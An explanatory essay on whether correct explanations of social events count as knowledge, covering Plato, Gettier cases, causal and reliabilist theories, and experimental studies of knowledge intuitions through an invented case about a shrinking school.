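# Can a correct explanation be justified without the scientific method? Lucky truth, knowledge and the explanation of social events

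## What it takes to know why something happened

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief. One of its oldest questions is how knowing something differs from merely being right about it. This question often arises over social events. People hold firm views on why a party lost an election, a strike broke out or a neighbourhood declined. Most of them have done no research on the matter, but some are still right. They might know why the event happened, have good reason for a belief that falls short of knowledge, or have been lucky. Philosophers disagree about what separates these cases and how much scientific research matters to the distinction.

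### Plato's jury and the road to Larissa

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (Fowler's translation, 1921), Socrates uses an example from the law courts to argue that knowledge is not simply true opinion. An Athenian jury has to decide about a robbery or an assault that the jurors did not see. The speakers are timed by a water-clock and have long enough to persuade the jurors, but not to teach them what happened. If the speakers persuade them of something true, the verdict is correct and the jurors have a true opinion. Socrates argues that they have still judged without knowledge, because only someone who saw the event could know what happened. He concludes that true opinion and knowledge must be different.

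Socrates gives two reasons here that fit together badly. If the jurors lack knowledge because the hearing is short, a longer one might give it to them, but if only an eyewitness can know, no hearing would be long enough. The classicist Myles Burnyeat thought this a real paradox. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, replies that Socrates restricts the eyewitness condition to certain facts, so people who were not there could know others. On Nawar's reading, both reasons require a person who knows to have got things right through some capacity of their own. Jurors persuaded by a skilled speaker have not done so, even when the speaker leads them to the truth. The restriction matters for explanations of social events. Nobody observes the cause of an election result directly, so if all knowledge required an eyewitness, most such explanations could not be known.

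In Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates says that someone who has never been to Larissa, a town in northern Greece, but has a correct opinion about the road will guide others there as well as someone who knows the way. Meno wonders why, then, anyone prizes knowledge more than true opinion, a puzzle philosophers now call the Meno problem. Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works were said to run away unless tied down. True opinions are fine things while they stay, but they slip out of the mind until the person fastens them with "causal reasoning". Another translation, which Haslanger quotes in *Text Analysis Presentation*, a university course handout, has "an account of the reason why". In both versions, knowing something partly means grasping why it is so. Socrates suggests that Themistocles and other Athenian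 statesmen guided their city by good opinion without knowledge, much as soothsayers do, which is why they could not pass their skill on to anyone else.

Travellers with a mistaken opinion about the road to Larissa soon discover the error, because they fail to arrive, but a mistaken verdict may go undetected forever, though Plato does not dwell on this difference. Someone who explains a social event is usually more like the juror than the guide, because the event is over and nobody can run it again.

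In Plato's *Theaetetus*, the mathematician Theaetetus recalls hearing that knowledge is true opinion accompanied by reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, the speakers reject this definition and the two others they consider, without offering a replacement.

### The school case

In an invented case, enrolment at a town's school has fallen because rising rents drove young families out of the town. A plausible rival explanation is that people are having fewer babies. Four residents believe the true explanation.

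Ann blames landlords for everything that goes wrong in the town, and she blames them for this too.

Ben read about it in a newspaper article on a survey of families who had moved away. Somebody fabricated the survey, but Ben does not know that, and nothing in the article would make an ordinary reader suspect it.

Carla is the school secretary. She spoke with most of the departing parents, and they told her about their rents.

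Dev compared districts and found that schools lost more pupils where rents had risen more. He also checked the birth figures, and births had not fallen enough to account for the loss.

In this case, unlike with real events, we are told which explanation is correct, so the people differ only in their basis for believing it.

### Truth, justification and knowledge

Whether the rent explanation is true depends only on what happened in the town. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at. It may be true that the coin landed heads even if nobody has any way to tell. Likewise, rents could have emptied the school without any resident suspecting it. Dev's figures don't make the explanation any truer, so Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev are all equally right.

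They also all believe it, in the strong sense that they are committed to it and don't merely think it likely. Most philosophers hold that a person can know only what they believe, but some disagree. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. The contestant thinks he is guessing, but he once learned the date and never quite forgot it. Radford thought the contestant knows the date without believing it.

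A belief is justified when something makes it reasonable or well founded, but a justified belief can still be false. A resident who had read honest reports of falling births across the country might reasonably but wrongly conclude that falling births explained the empty classrooms.

A person can have good reasons for a belief without holding it because of them. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and then, because a black cat crosses the street, decides that it is dangerous. Her evidence gives her what philosophers call propositional justification, but she lacks doxastic justification because she doesn't base her belief on that evidence. Doxastic justification seems more closely tied to knowledge. Ann could easily be in Ingrid's position. Dev might have posted his figures through her letterbox,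 and she might have glanced at them and kept her belief for the same reason as before.

Philosophers also disagree about where justification comes from. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is in some sense inside the believer, such as the person's evidence. Ben's evidence looks the same to him as it would if the survey were genuine, so an internalist of this kind has to say that he and the reader of an honest survey are equally justified. Externalists allow facts outside the believer to count, such as how often a way of forming beliefs leads to true ones, so they can say that the two readers differ in justification.

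If someone flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, few people would say that they knew. Knowledge is true belief that also meets some further condition, one that rules out this sort of luck. Philosophers still disagree about what that condition is, and few now defend the obvious proposal that knowledge is just justified true belief.

Everyday speech is looser than this. A teacher who asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to count right answers, and some philosophers accept a lightweight sense of "know" in which true belief is enough. Sociologists often don't even require the belief to be true. Kurzman (1994), in *Epistemology and the Sociology of Knowledge*, defines knowledge as belief that people believe to be true. By that definition, the residents who blame falling births have knowledge. This suits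 a study of how communities come to accept things, but it cannot help anyone tell insight from error. Kurzman also complained that philosophers make claims about what "knowledge" means in real life without researching how people use the word. That complaint was fair in 1994, but researchers have since begun to ask people, and a 2013 study found that many ordinary speakers react to Radford's quiz contestant much as Radford did.

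### What an explanation claims

To explain why something happened is to identify what made the difference to whether it happened. On James Woodward's influential account, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), an explanation describes how the outcome would have changed if the cause had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes this as answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

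Two things can be correlated without either explaining the other. In Woodward's example, falling air pressure causes both a drop in a barometer's reading and a storm. If someone nailed the dial in place at a height chosen by a random number generator, storms would come or stay away just as before. Setting the dial this way is an intervention in Woodward's sense, an idealised experiment on one factor. The intervention must be the only reason the factor changes, must affect the outcome only through that factor, and must not be correlated with other causes of the outcome. A drug trial fails the third condition if the patients who get the drug were healthier to begin with, and the second if they recover because being chosen gave them hope.

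In the school case, the rent explanation implies that if rents had stayed the same, with everything else in the town left alone, the families would have stayed and the school would have kept its pupils. The births explanation implies that the school would have shrunk even with steady rents. Letting boards in front gardens would also go along with the falling roll, but taking them down would not bring any children back. A rent freeze would be closer to the right sort of intervention, unless the council brought in free nursery places on the same day, because then nobody could tell which of the two had kept the families. The explanation has to describe correctly what would happen if somebody froze the rents, even if nobody could do so in practice.

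On Woodward's account, a generalisation can explain if it keeps holding under some range of interventions, even when it breaks down outside that range. An older view held that every explanation must rest on a law of nature, a generalisation without exceptions, but social research has few of these, if any. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it until someone pulls too hard. Similarly, the generalisation that rising rents drive out young families may hold in a town of tenants and fail in a town where most families own their homes, and it can still explain what happened among the tenants.

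Woodward's 2000 paper covers only general or repeatable outcomes, not particular events such as the decline of one school. Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, starts from particular events and reaches a similar view. To explain why a window broke, Strevens begins with every physical influence on it and discards those that affected only the details, such as the exact pattern of the cracks. The remaining influences are the ones that made a difference to whether it broke. The idea of making a difference therefore applies to single events too, although they raise difficulties of their own, for example when a second cause would have produced the same result. If births had also been about to collapse, the school might have lost its pupils even with steady rents, and the simple test would wrongly rule out the landlords as a cause.

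### How people find an explanation and how they support it

There is no agreed list of steps that make an inquiry scientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* includes systematic observation, experiment, inductive and deductive reasoning, model-building and hypothesis testing among the usual activities, and reports that very few philosophers still argue for a single method common to all the sciences. A working definition narrow enough to be useful is the systematic testing of a claim against rival claims, by procedures that other people can check and repeat.

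Dev's inquiry fits this description. If rents are to blame, the districts with the steepest rises should lose the most pupils. If births are to blame, the size of each new class should follow the number of babies born some years earlier, whatever happens to rents. Someone else can check the same records and either reach the same result or find the mistake. The test is imperfect because Dev did not set the rents himself, and districts where they soared may differ from the others in ways that also push families out. Carla, unlike Dev, asked the people who decided to leave, but she did not compare their answers with the births explanation, and nobody else can easily repeat her conversations.

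The value of this sort of testing in social matters is debatable. In *What is social scientific knowledge?*, a post on his blog Understanding Society, the philosopher Daniel Little says that calling social research "science" amounts to claiming that its results deserve substantially more credit than the writings of casual observers. Little thinks this claim can be defended, because social researchers have sound ways of testing causal hypotheses. He grants, though, that social predictions are notoriously unreliable, and that social science has nothing like the working aircraft and electronics that give us reason to trust physics. The case for social research over casual observation then has to rest largely on the testing itself.

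A claim can come from anywhere before somebody tests it. In *Experience and Prediction*, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach observed that thinkers seldom find a theorem in the way they later present it to the public (Reichenbach, 1938). He left the study of their actual thinking to psychology. Epistemology was to study a cleaned-up version, in which each step leads properly to the next. The terms he coined, "context of discovery" and "context of justification", became standard. In *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, Aufrecht (2018) warns that Reichenbach's own use of them was more complicated than the one that caught on. She quotes a plain modern version from Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, who distinguish the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether it is justified.

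Karl Popper drew a similar distinction in the 1930s, and for decades many philosophers took it to mean that an idea's origin has no bearing on its merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes an older view, that being obtained by the right method was what made a result secure. On Reichenbach and Popper's view, Dev's comparison of districts would be just as strong if he had got the idea about rents from one of Ann's tirades at the bus stop.

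Evidence can justify a claim without justifying everyone who believes it. Whether a claim is justified depends on the evidence that exists for it, whoever gathered that evidence, but whether a person is justified in believing it depends on what their belief rests on. Part of the history of the belief therefore matters. Dev's figures support the rent explanation no matter who puts it forward. But they don't justify Ann's belief as long as she holds it out of dislike for landlords, and Carla, who has never seen the figures, has to rely on what the parents told her.

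## Justified beliefs that are true by accident

If good evidence is enough for justification, Ben is justified in believing what he read about the rents. Yet few people would say that he knows why the school shrank, because somebody made the survey up. Cases like his threaten the view that knowledge is justified true belief, which philosophers often shorten to JTB. On this view a person S knows a proposition p if and only if:

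- p is true,
- S believes that p, and
- S is justified in believing that p.

Most philosophers accept that knowledge requires all three conditions. The problem is the claim that meeting all three is enough.

The American philosopher Edmund Gettier attacked the claim that justified true belief (JTB) is knowledge in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), a paper of less than three pages. He was responding to two recent definitions of knowledge. Roderick Chisholm's required the believer to have adequate evidence, and A. J. Ayer's required "the right to be sure". Textbooks often say that philosophers had held the JTB view since Plato, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a convenient fiction and says that critics of the analysis were the first to set it out, in the twentieth century. Gettier wrote only that Plato seemed to consider such a definition in the *Theaetetus*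 and perhaps accepted one in the *Meno*.

### Gettier's two cases

Gettier assumes that people can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that someone who is justified in believing one thing, and correctly deduces another from it, is justified in believing the conclusion too.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His conclusion is true, and he reasoned properly from strong evidence. But he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he has not counted those.

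In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. An either-or statement is true if one half is true, so evidence about the Ford supports the whole statement. In fact, Jones owns no Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Hardly anyone would form such a belief, but one example is enough to refute the claim that justified true belief always amounts to knowledge.

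A justified explanation can also be true by accident. A fifth resident of the school's town might have good but misleading evidence that the council had demolished a block of flats, and infer that something to do with housing had emptied the school. This conclusion is true, because rents emptied the school, but the resident doesn't know it, just as Smith doesn't know his conclusion about the coins.

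Philosophers described similar cases long before Gettier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one from Dharmottara, an Indian philosopher writing around 770, in which thirsty people see a mirage, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock.

### The stopped clock and the fake barns

Bertrand Russell published the best-known forerunner in 1948. In the version in Cambridge University Press' *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018), someone walking past a wall clock reads the time as 9:12. This is correct, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell was only arguing that true belief is not enough for knowledge, and did not try to show that the passer-by was justified. The philosopher Israel Scheffler noticed in the 1960s that justification is easy to add. Griffin suggests, for example, that a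 repairer might just have returned the clock and promised that it worked perfectly.

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) gives another famous example. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and points out a barn. He has excellent eyesight and plenty of time to look. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that travellers on the road always mistake for real barns, but the one he points out happens to be real. Goldman thought most people would say Henry knows it is a barn, but would change their minds when they heard about the fakes.

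The luck in these two cases is different. The clock's reading has nothing to do with the time of day, so the belief based on it is true only by coincidence. Philosophers call this intervening luck, following Duncan Pritchard. Henry sees a real barn in the normal way, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. Smith has intervening luck in both of Gettier's cases, as do the people who found water under a rock.

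Ben's luck is intervening as well, since nobody surveyed the families whose answers he thinks he has read. For an example of environmental luck, suppose instead that his newspaper had reported an honest survey, but that every other paper at the newsagent's that morning carried an invented one, each blaming a different cause. Ben took the honest paper because it was on top of the pile. He would then have learned about the rents in much the usual way, from people who had found out about them, but he could easily have picked up another paper and believed something false.

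It is less clear that environmental luck rules out knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists deny that Henry knows, but some of them do not regard his as a genuine Gettier case. Any barn could conceivably be a fake, even in a district with none, and the fakes near Henry only make that possibility worth taking seriously. Goldman asked whether it would still be serious if the only fakes were in Sweden, and left open whether that question has a correct answer. A reader of honest news faces the same uncertainty, because there is always some false reporting somewhere.

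### A recipe for counterexamples

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that most definitions of knowledge designed to exclude Gettier's examples would face similar counterexamples, and gave a procedure for producing them. The procedure applies to any analysis of knowledge as true belief plus some further ingredient that is closely tied to truth but does not guarantee it. She starts with a belief that has enough of the ingredient for knowledge but is false through bad luck. There must be such beliefs, or the ingredient would guarantee truth. She then adds a stroke of good luck that makes the belief true without affecting the ingredient. The believer now meets every condition in the analysis, but is right only by accident.

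In an example from Zagzebski, Mary looks into her dimly lit living room from fifteen feet away and thinks she sees her husband in his usual chair, where she has seen him many times before. The man is his brother, who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is false, though she formed it in a way that almost always works. If her husband were also in the room, on the other side where she couldn't see him, her belief would be true and her grounds for it would be the same.

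The same procedure produces Ben's case. In the first version, rents in the town stayed level and the school emptied because births fell. Ben reads the article with the invented survey and, through no fault of his own, comes to believe falsely that rising rents drove the families out. In the second version, the article and Ben's thoughts about it are the same, but rising rents really did drive the families out. Ben's belief is now true, although his grounds for it are no better or worse than before.

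Dev could still be right by accident after doing research, because his comparison of districts makes the rent explanation likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that in every other district developers had replaced family homes with luxury flats. This raised the average rent, but the schools emptied because the homes were gone. Dev would find the pattern he expected, but for a reason he had not thought of. If rents themselves had emptied the schools only in his own town, he too would be right by accident, as scientists occasionally have been.

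In the 1960s and 1970s, many philosophers tried adding a condition that no further truth would undermine the belief if the believer learned of it. Ben would fail this test, since he would give up his belief on learning that the survey was invented. Zagzebski responds with the case of Dr Jones, who diagnoses a virus in a patient who has all its symptoms and very high levels of antibodies against it. All her evidence is true, and nothing available to her counts significantly against her diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection because of a quirk in the patient's biochemistry. The patient has also just caught the virus Dr Jones diagnosed, too recently for it to have had any effect. Her diagnosis is correct, but the infection that makes it correct has nothing to do with her evidence.

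A stricter version of the condition could exclude Dr Jones by counting every truth that anyone might ever discover. However, no false belief would pass that test, because its own falsehood would be among those truths, so listing truth as a separate condition would be pointless. Goldman also mentioned a problem he credited to Gilbert Harman. Some true statement that would undermine a person's justification can almost always be found, so on the strict version people would know very little.

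Zagzebski saw a few ways out of the Gettier problem. Philosophers could insist that justification guarantees truth, though few have wanted to. They could loosen the connection between justification and truth so far that luck no longer seems to matter, and count Gettier's Smith as knowing. Or they could accept that no further condition will be enough by itself and add something about luck to the definition of knowledge. She thought the problem arises because a justified belief only has to be formed in a way that usually leads to the truth, whereas knowledge requires that it led to the truth in this case.

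### Banning false premises

In both of Gettier's cases Smith reasons from a false belief, that Jones will get the job in the first and that Jones owns a Ford in the second. Michael Clark proposed an early repair in 1963, that a person knows something only if all their grounds for it are true, along with their grounds for those grounds. Ben seems to fail this test, as he should, because he relies on the false premise that somebody surveyed the departing families. Ten years later Robert Meyers and Kenneth Stern defended JTB with a similar idea. They held that a false proposition cannot justify anything, which would mean Smith was never justified.

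Richard Feldman (1974), in *An alleged defect in Gettier counter-examples*, answered with a case that has no false premise. Nogot, a colleague who has always been honest with Smith, tells him that he owns a Ford and shows him a certificate to prove it. Nogot owns no Ford, but someone else in the office does. Smith could infer first that Nogot owns a Ford, and then that someone in the office does. Feldman has him skip the false first step. Smith reasons instead that someone in the office has told him they own a Ford, has shown him a certificate and has always been honest with him. This is true, and Smith knows it. He concludes directly that someone in the office owns a Ford, which is also true, but his belief isn't knowledge.

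Ben could reason in the same way. A newspaper that is normally accurate has reported that rents drove the families out, so probably they did. His premise is true, but he still does not know that they did. Other cases involve no reasoning. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a perfect robot dog, but a real dog is hiding a few feet away. He has not inferred his belief from anything false, because he has simply looked.

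Clark's rule also excludes some people who do know. Keith Lehrer imagined a man, Smith, who thinks that his colleagues Jones and Brown both own Fords and concludes that someone in the office does. Smith is wrong about Brown, but he knows that Jones owns a Ford, and that is enough for him to know that someone in the office does. In the same way, Carla could have misunderstood one of the parents she spoke to and still know from the others why families were leaving.

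### Requiring a link between fact and belief

*A Causal Theory of Knowing* (Goldman, 1967) had earlier suggested a different diagnosis, that Smith's belief about Barcelona is not knowledge because Brown's being there played no part in producing it. If Smith had received a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, his belief might well have been knowledge. Goldman proposed that a person knows an empirical fact if and only if that fact is causally connected, in an appropriate way, with the person's believing it. Perception and memory are appropriate connections, and so is a longer causal chain if the believer correctly reconstructs its important links by well-supported inferences.

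In his main example, a traveller sees solidified lava around a mountain and infers that it erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, the traveller knows that it did erupt. But suppose that somebody cleared all the lava away, and that a century later a man who had never heard of the eruption scattered fresh lava there to make it look as if there had been one. The traveller makes the same inference and is right, but does not know that the mountain erupted, because the eruption had no influence on the lava they see. Ben's article is like the scattered lava, because its author had no idea that the rents had emptied the school.

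A person can know a fact that did not cause their belief, since the fact and the belief can have the same cause. If knowledge of the future is possible, someone whose friend says on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday knows that he will go, because the friend's intention causes both the trip and the listener's belief. If the friend changes his mind, and kidnappers then force him downtown at gunpoint, the listener was right but did not know.

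Fake barns are a problem for this theory. The real barn causes Henry's belief through ordinary eyesight, so by Goldman's 1967 standard he knows that it is a barn. In 1976 Goldman concluded that his analysis could not deal with the case. He stopped requiring a causal link between fact and belief and asked instead whether the believer could tell the truth apart from the relevant alternatives, which led him towards a theory based on reliability. But the case only counts against the causal theory if Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn. Someone who thinks that environmental luck does not prevent knowledge can keep the theory, at least as far as this example goes.

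### Causal links and beliefs about causes

The causal theory is harder to apply when the fact is itself about a cause. Eruptions and trips downtown are events, and events leave traces. But the fact that rising rents drove families out of a town is a connection between events, and it is not obvious how a connection can cause anyone to believe in it.

Carla has the clearest claim to know. High rents led the parents to leave and to tell her why, and she believed the explanation because they told her. Goldman's treatment of testimony fits her case well, as long as she is right to think the parents were sincere.

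Ann's case shows that a causal link between the fact and her belief is not enough for knowledge. She walks past the letting boards and the empty classrooms, so the high rents and the shrinking school both help to produce her belief. But the causal connection between the rents and the shrinking school does not, since she would have blamed the landlords even if a fall in births had been responsible. The causal theory excludes her only because it also requires well-supported inferences. Goldman said explicitly that lucky guesses about the causal chain do not yield knowledge.

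Dev's case falls in between. Goldman accepted that people can know general facts through their instances. Someone who has seen many people die can know that everyone is mortal, because each death helps to cause the belief. Dev's districts are also instances of a pattern, but the pattern alone is not enough for him to know that rents caused it.

If believers must correctly reconstruct the causal chain, they need a correct causal explanation of their evidence. To know from lava that a mountain erupted, the traveller has to be right about where lava comes from and how it got there. Goldman required these background beliefs to be true and considered requiring people to know them too. On that stricter version, a person without any causal knowledge could learn nothing about the past from its traces. Ordinary people do learn about the past in this way, for example when they see wet streets and realise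 that it has rained. If the stricter version is right, they must already have a good deal of causal knowledge that they have never tested scientifically.

It is unclear how much of the chain a person has to reconstruct. Goldman described a reporter who sees an event and files an accurate story, which the newspaper misprints as a denial that the event took place. A reader overlooks the word "not" and so forms a true belief. The chain from the event to the belief is unbroken, but the reader is wrong about how it went and so doesn't know that the event took place. Something similar would apply to Ben if whoever invented the survey had first heard gossip about the rents. The rents would then be a distant cause of his belief, but he would still be wrong to think that anyone had surveyed the families. Goldman required a person to reconstruct only the important links, and admitted that it was difficult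 to say in general which those are.

### Whether other people share the verdict

All these arguments rely on readers agreeing that Smith, Henry or Ben does not know. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, tested this kind of judgment on undergraduates at Rutgers University. In their story, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He does not know that thieves stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

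About three quarters of the 66 students of European descent chose "only believes", the usual answer among philosophers. More than half of the 23 students of East Asian descent said that Bob really knows, as did about six in ten of the 23 whose families came from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. The researchers had expected a difference between students of European and East Asian descent, because earlier work suggested that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes. They argued that philosophers could no longer assume that everyone shared their reactions to such cases.

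Later studies have cast doubt on this difference, which came from small groups of 23. Kim and Yuan repeated the test in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition* (2015) and did not find it. In 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that participants in each of four countries, Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, denied knowledge in some cases of justified true belief. The researchers suggested that this reaction might belong to a universal, perhaps innate, way of thinking about knowledge. A second study by Machery's group, published the same year, covered 24 sites in 23 countries. Its participants attributed knowledge significantly less often in Gettier cases than in clear cases of justified true belief.

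Agreement is weaker in cases like Henry's. In *Knowledge and Luck*, Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015) had participants read about Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal's species. In one version, but not in the control, the animal is the only one of its kind among many of an almost identical species, so Darrel could easily have been wrong. Participants who read this version and those who read the control (98 people in total) did not differ significantly in how often they said that Darrel knew.

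Hall, Schmidt and colleagues then ran a much larger test (*Registered Replication Report*, 2024), with 4,724 participants in 19 regions of the world. They used three stories, including Darrel's, and had each participant judge more than one kind of case. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases than in the lucky ones. Darrel's story produced the smallest difference. It was about the size of the difference in the original experiment, which probably had too few participants to detect it. Hall and colleagues suspect that details with no bearing on knowledge, such as what the character is like, also affect people's answers.

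So people in many countries seem less willing to call a lucky belief knowledge, but the tendency is far from uniform. The experiments described here used simple stories about cars and animals, and none asked about an explanation of a social event, so they support the verdict on Ben only indirectly.

### Philosophers who keep an older definition

Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, reports that most philosophers accept Gettier's result, though a small and growing number do not. Crispin Sartwell went furthest, arguing in two papers in the early 1990s that knowledge is merely true belief. He took knowledge to be the goal of inquiry into whether something is so. In his view, we value justification because it helps us reach the truth. It is therefore a means of reaching that goal, or of checking that we have reached it, and a means isn't part of its goal. Sartwell argued that if justification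 had some value apart from truth, inquiry would have two separate goals and knowledge would not be a single thing.

On this view Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and all four residents know why the school shrank. One objection is that a lucky guess would then be knowledge too. Sartwell replied that a guess is not a belief, because believing something takes a commitment that fits with the rest of what a person thinks. Weinberg and colleagues asked adults in New Jersey about a similar case, in which Dave sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and is right about half the time. Almost none of them said that Dave knew the coin would land heads on an occasion when he was right. Sartwell could answer that Dave only has a hunch, but he cannot say that about Ann, who is firmly committed to her view of landlords and fits her other beliefs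 around it. He has to accept that she knows, and can criticise her only for thinking in a way that will often mislead her.

Job de Grefte, in *Knowledge as Justified True Belief* (2023), defends the view that knowledge is justified true belief against Gettier's cases. He accepts that people in these cases lack knowledge, but denies that their beliefs are justified. On his account, justification depends on how reliably a way of forming beliefs leads to the truth, and the right version of this idea does not count beliefs that are true by luck as justified.

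Zagzebski's procedure is still a problem for this defence. If a belief can be justified in de Grefte's sense and yet false, it is hard to see why good luck could not make it true without changing its justification. If it cannot be false, truth is no longer needed as a separate condition for knowledge. His view is also externalist. If he is right, Ben's belief is not even justified, because of what somebody did before the newspaper went to press.

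## Beliefs justified by a reliable way of forming them

De Grefte's defence of JTB builds on process reliabilism, an older theory of justification. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) gave the theory its classic form. On this view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it generally produces true beliefs. A process is any mental operation that takes an input, such as an experience or an earlier belief, and produces a new belief.

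Goldman wanted to explain justification without using words like "evidence" or "good grounds", which already contain the idea. He first rejected the simpler proposal that a belief is justified if the person is psychologically unable to doubt it. During the Watergate affair, someone dazzled by the presidency might have been unable to doubt Richard Nixon's word even after the most damaging evidence came out, but that would not have justified their trust. He also rejected the proposal that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees its truth. In his counterexample, a fraudulent logic teacher has told Humperdink that any either-or statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink believes one such statement because of this rule, without noticing that its seventh part is "I exist", which makes the statement true for anyone who believes it. His belief is guaranteed to be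 true, but he isn't justified in holding it.

Both proposals ignore why the person holds the belief. Goldman listed some ways of forming beliefs that do not justify them, including wishful thinking, guesswork, emotional attachment and hasty generalisation, and some that do, including perception, memory and good reasoning. He concluded that the difference is reliability, the share of true beliefs among those that a process produces. Reliability comes in degrees, as justification does. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing they saw one than someone who glimpses one far away, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability, but he did not require perfection.

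### Inference and neglected evidence

Even perfect logic yields false conclusions from false premises, and a good memory will faithfully preserve a mistake. Goldman therefore called a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. He proposed two rules:

- A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, as seeing does not.
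- A belief is justified if it comes from a conditionally reliable process, and the beliefs that process started from are themselves justified.

On this theory, whether a belief is justified depends on its whole history. Ann might reason that landlords cause everything that goes wrong in the town, that the school's shrinking is one of those things, and that landlords therefore caused it. Her logic is valid, but her belief is not justified, because her first premise comes from resentment. Goldman accepted that, in one sense, a person like Ann has done as well as possible from where she started, but he thought this sense had less to do with knowledge.

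Goldman mentions a weakness of the rule for inference in a note. Every step in a chain of reasoning can be reliable while the whole chain is not. If each step is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent and one error spoils the result, then a chain of five steps gives the right answer only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Explanations of social events often have several steps. Goldman answers that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory could tighten the rules.

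Goldman also considered people who ignore evidence they have. Suppose a man's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his apparent memories of that time are not real. He has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman thought that these beliefs come from a reliable process but are not justified. He therefore added a condition for justification: the person must not have had another reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief.

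If "available" covered every kind of research, few people's beliefs about society would be justified. Goldman asked whether scientific procedures were available to people who lived before science, and he thought a belief could be justified even if gathering more evidence would have changed the person's mind. He had in mind smaller efforts, such as recalling what one has already learned and working out what it implies. Carla therefore doesn't lose her justification by failing to do Dev's research. She might lose it if an official she trusted had told her, wrongly, that births in the town had halved, and she had never considered what this meant for her belief.

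*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) summarises a counterexample to this condition by the American philosopher Laurence BonJour. Cecil is a historian who answers a historical question correctly by reliable methods. He also owns a crystal ball that generally answers such questions correctly, though this time it would have given a wrong answer. Consulting it would have led him to give up his belief, so Goldman's condition implies that the belief is not justified. But blaming a historian for not using a crystal ball seems absurd. The condition has to specify which methods a person ought to use, and a method's reliability is not enough to make it one of them.

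### Being justified without knowing that the process is reliable

Goldman does not mention experiments, statistics or rival hypotheses in his rules. Someone who explains an event by asking the people involved can be justified on the same terms as a researcher, if asking them leads to true explanations often enough. The person need not know that it does, or have thought about it.

Goldman supported this with the case of someone who has forgotten their evidence. A resident might have learned years ago from a sound report why the town's cinema closed, and now remember the reason but not the report. They could not defend the belief if asked, but Goldman would still count it as justified. He also argued that if justification required a further belief about where one's beliefs come from, young children and animals would have no justified beliefs.

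If beliefs are justified by being formed in a reliable way, it seems too easy to show that a source is reliable. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, without any earlier reason to trust it. Each time the gauge reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full, and after many such readings she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Someone could do the same with their own explanations of local events, counting each one as correct because it seems correct, and conclude that they are good at explaining such events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the problem affects every theory that allows people to trust a source before they have grounds to think it reliable. One suggested remedy is to reject any investigation that could never have counted against the source.

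### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour argued that reliability alone cannot justify a belief. He described several people whose clairvoyance leads them to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Samantha believes this despite evidence that he is elsewhere. Casper has often tried and failed to confirm his powers, and Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such powers. Goldman's condition about neglected evidence counts all three beliefs as unjustified, because each person would give up the belief if they thought properly about what they had already learned.

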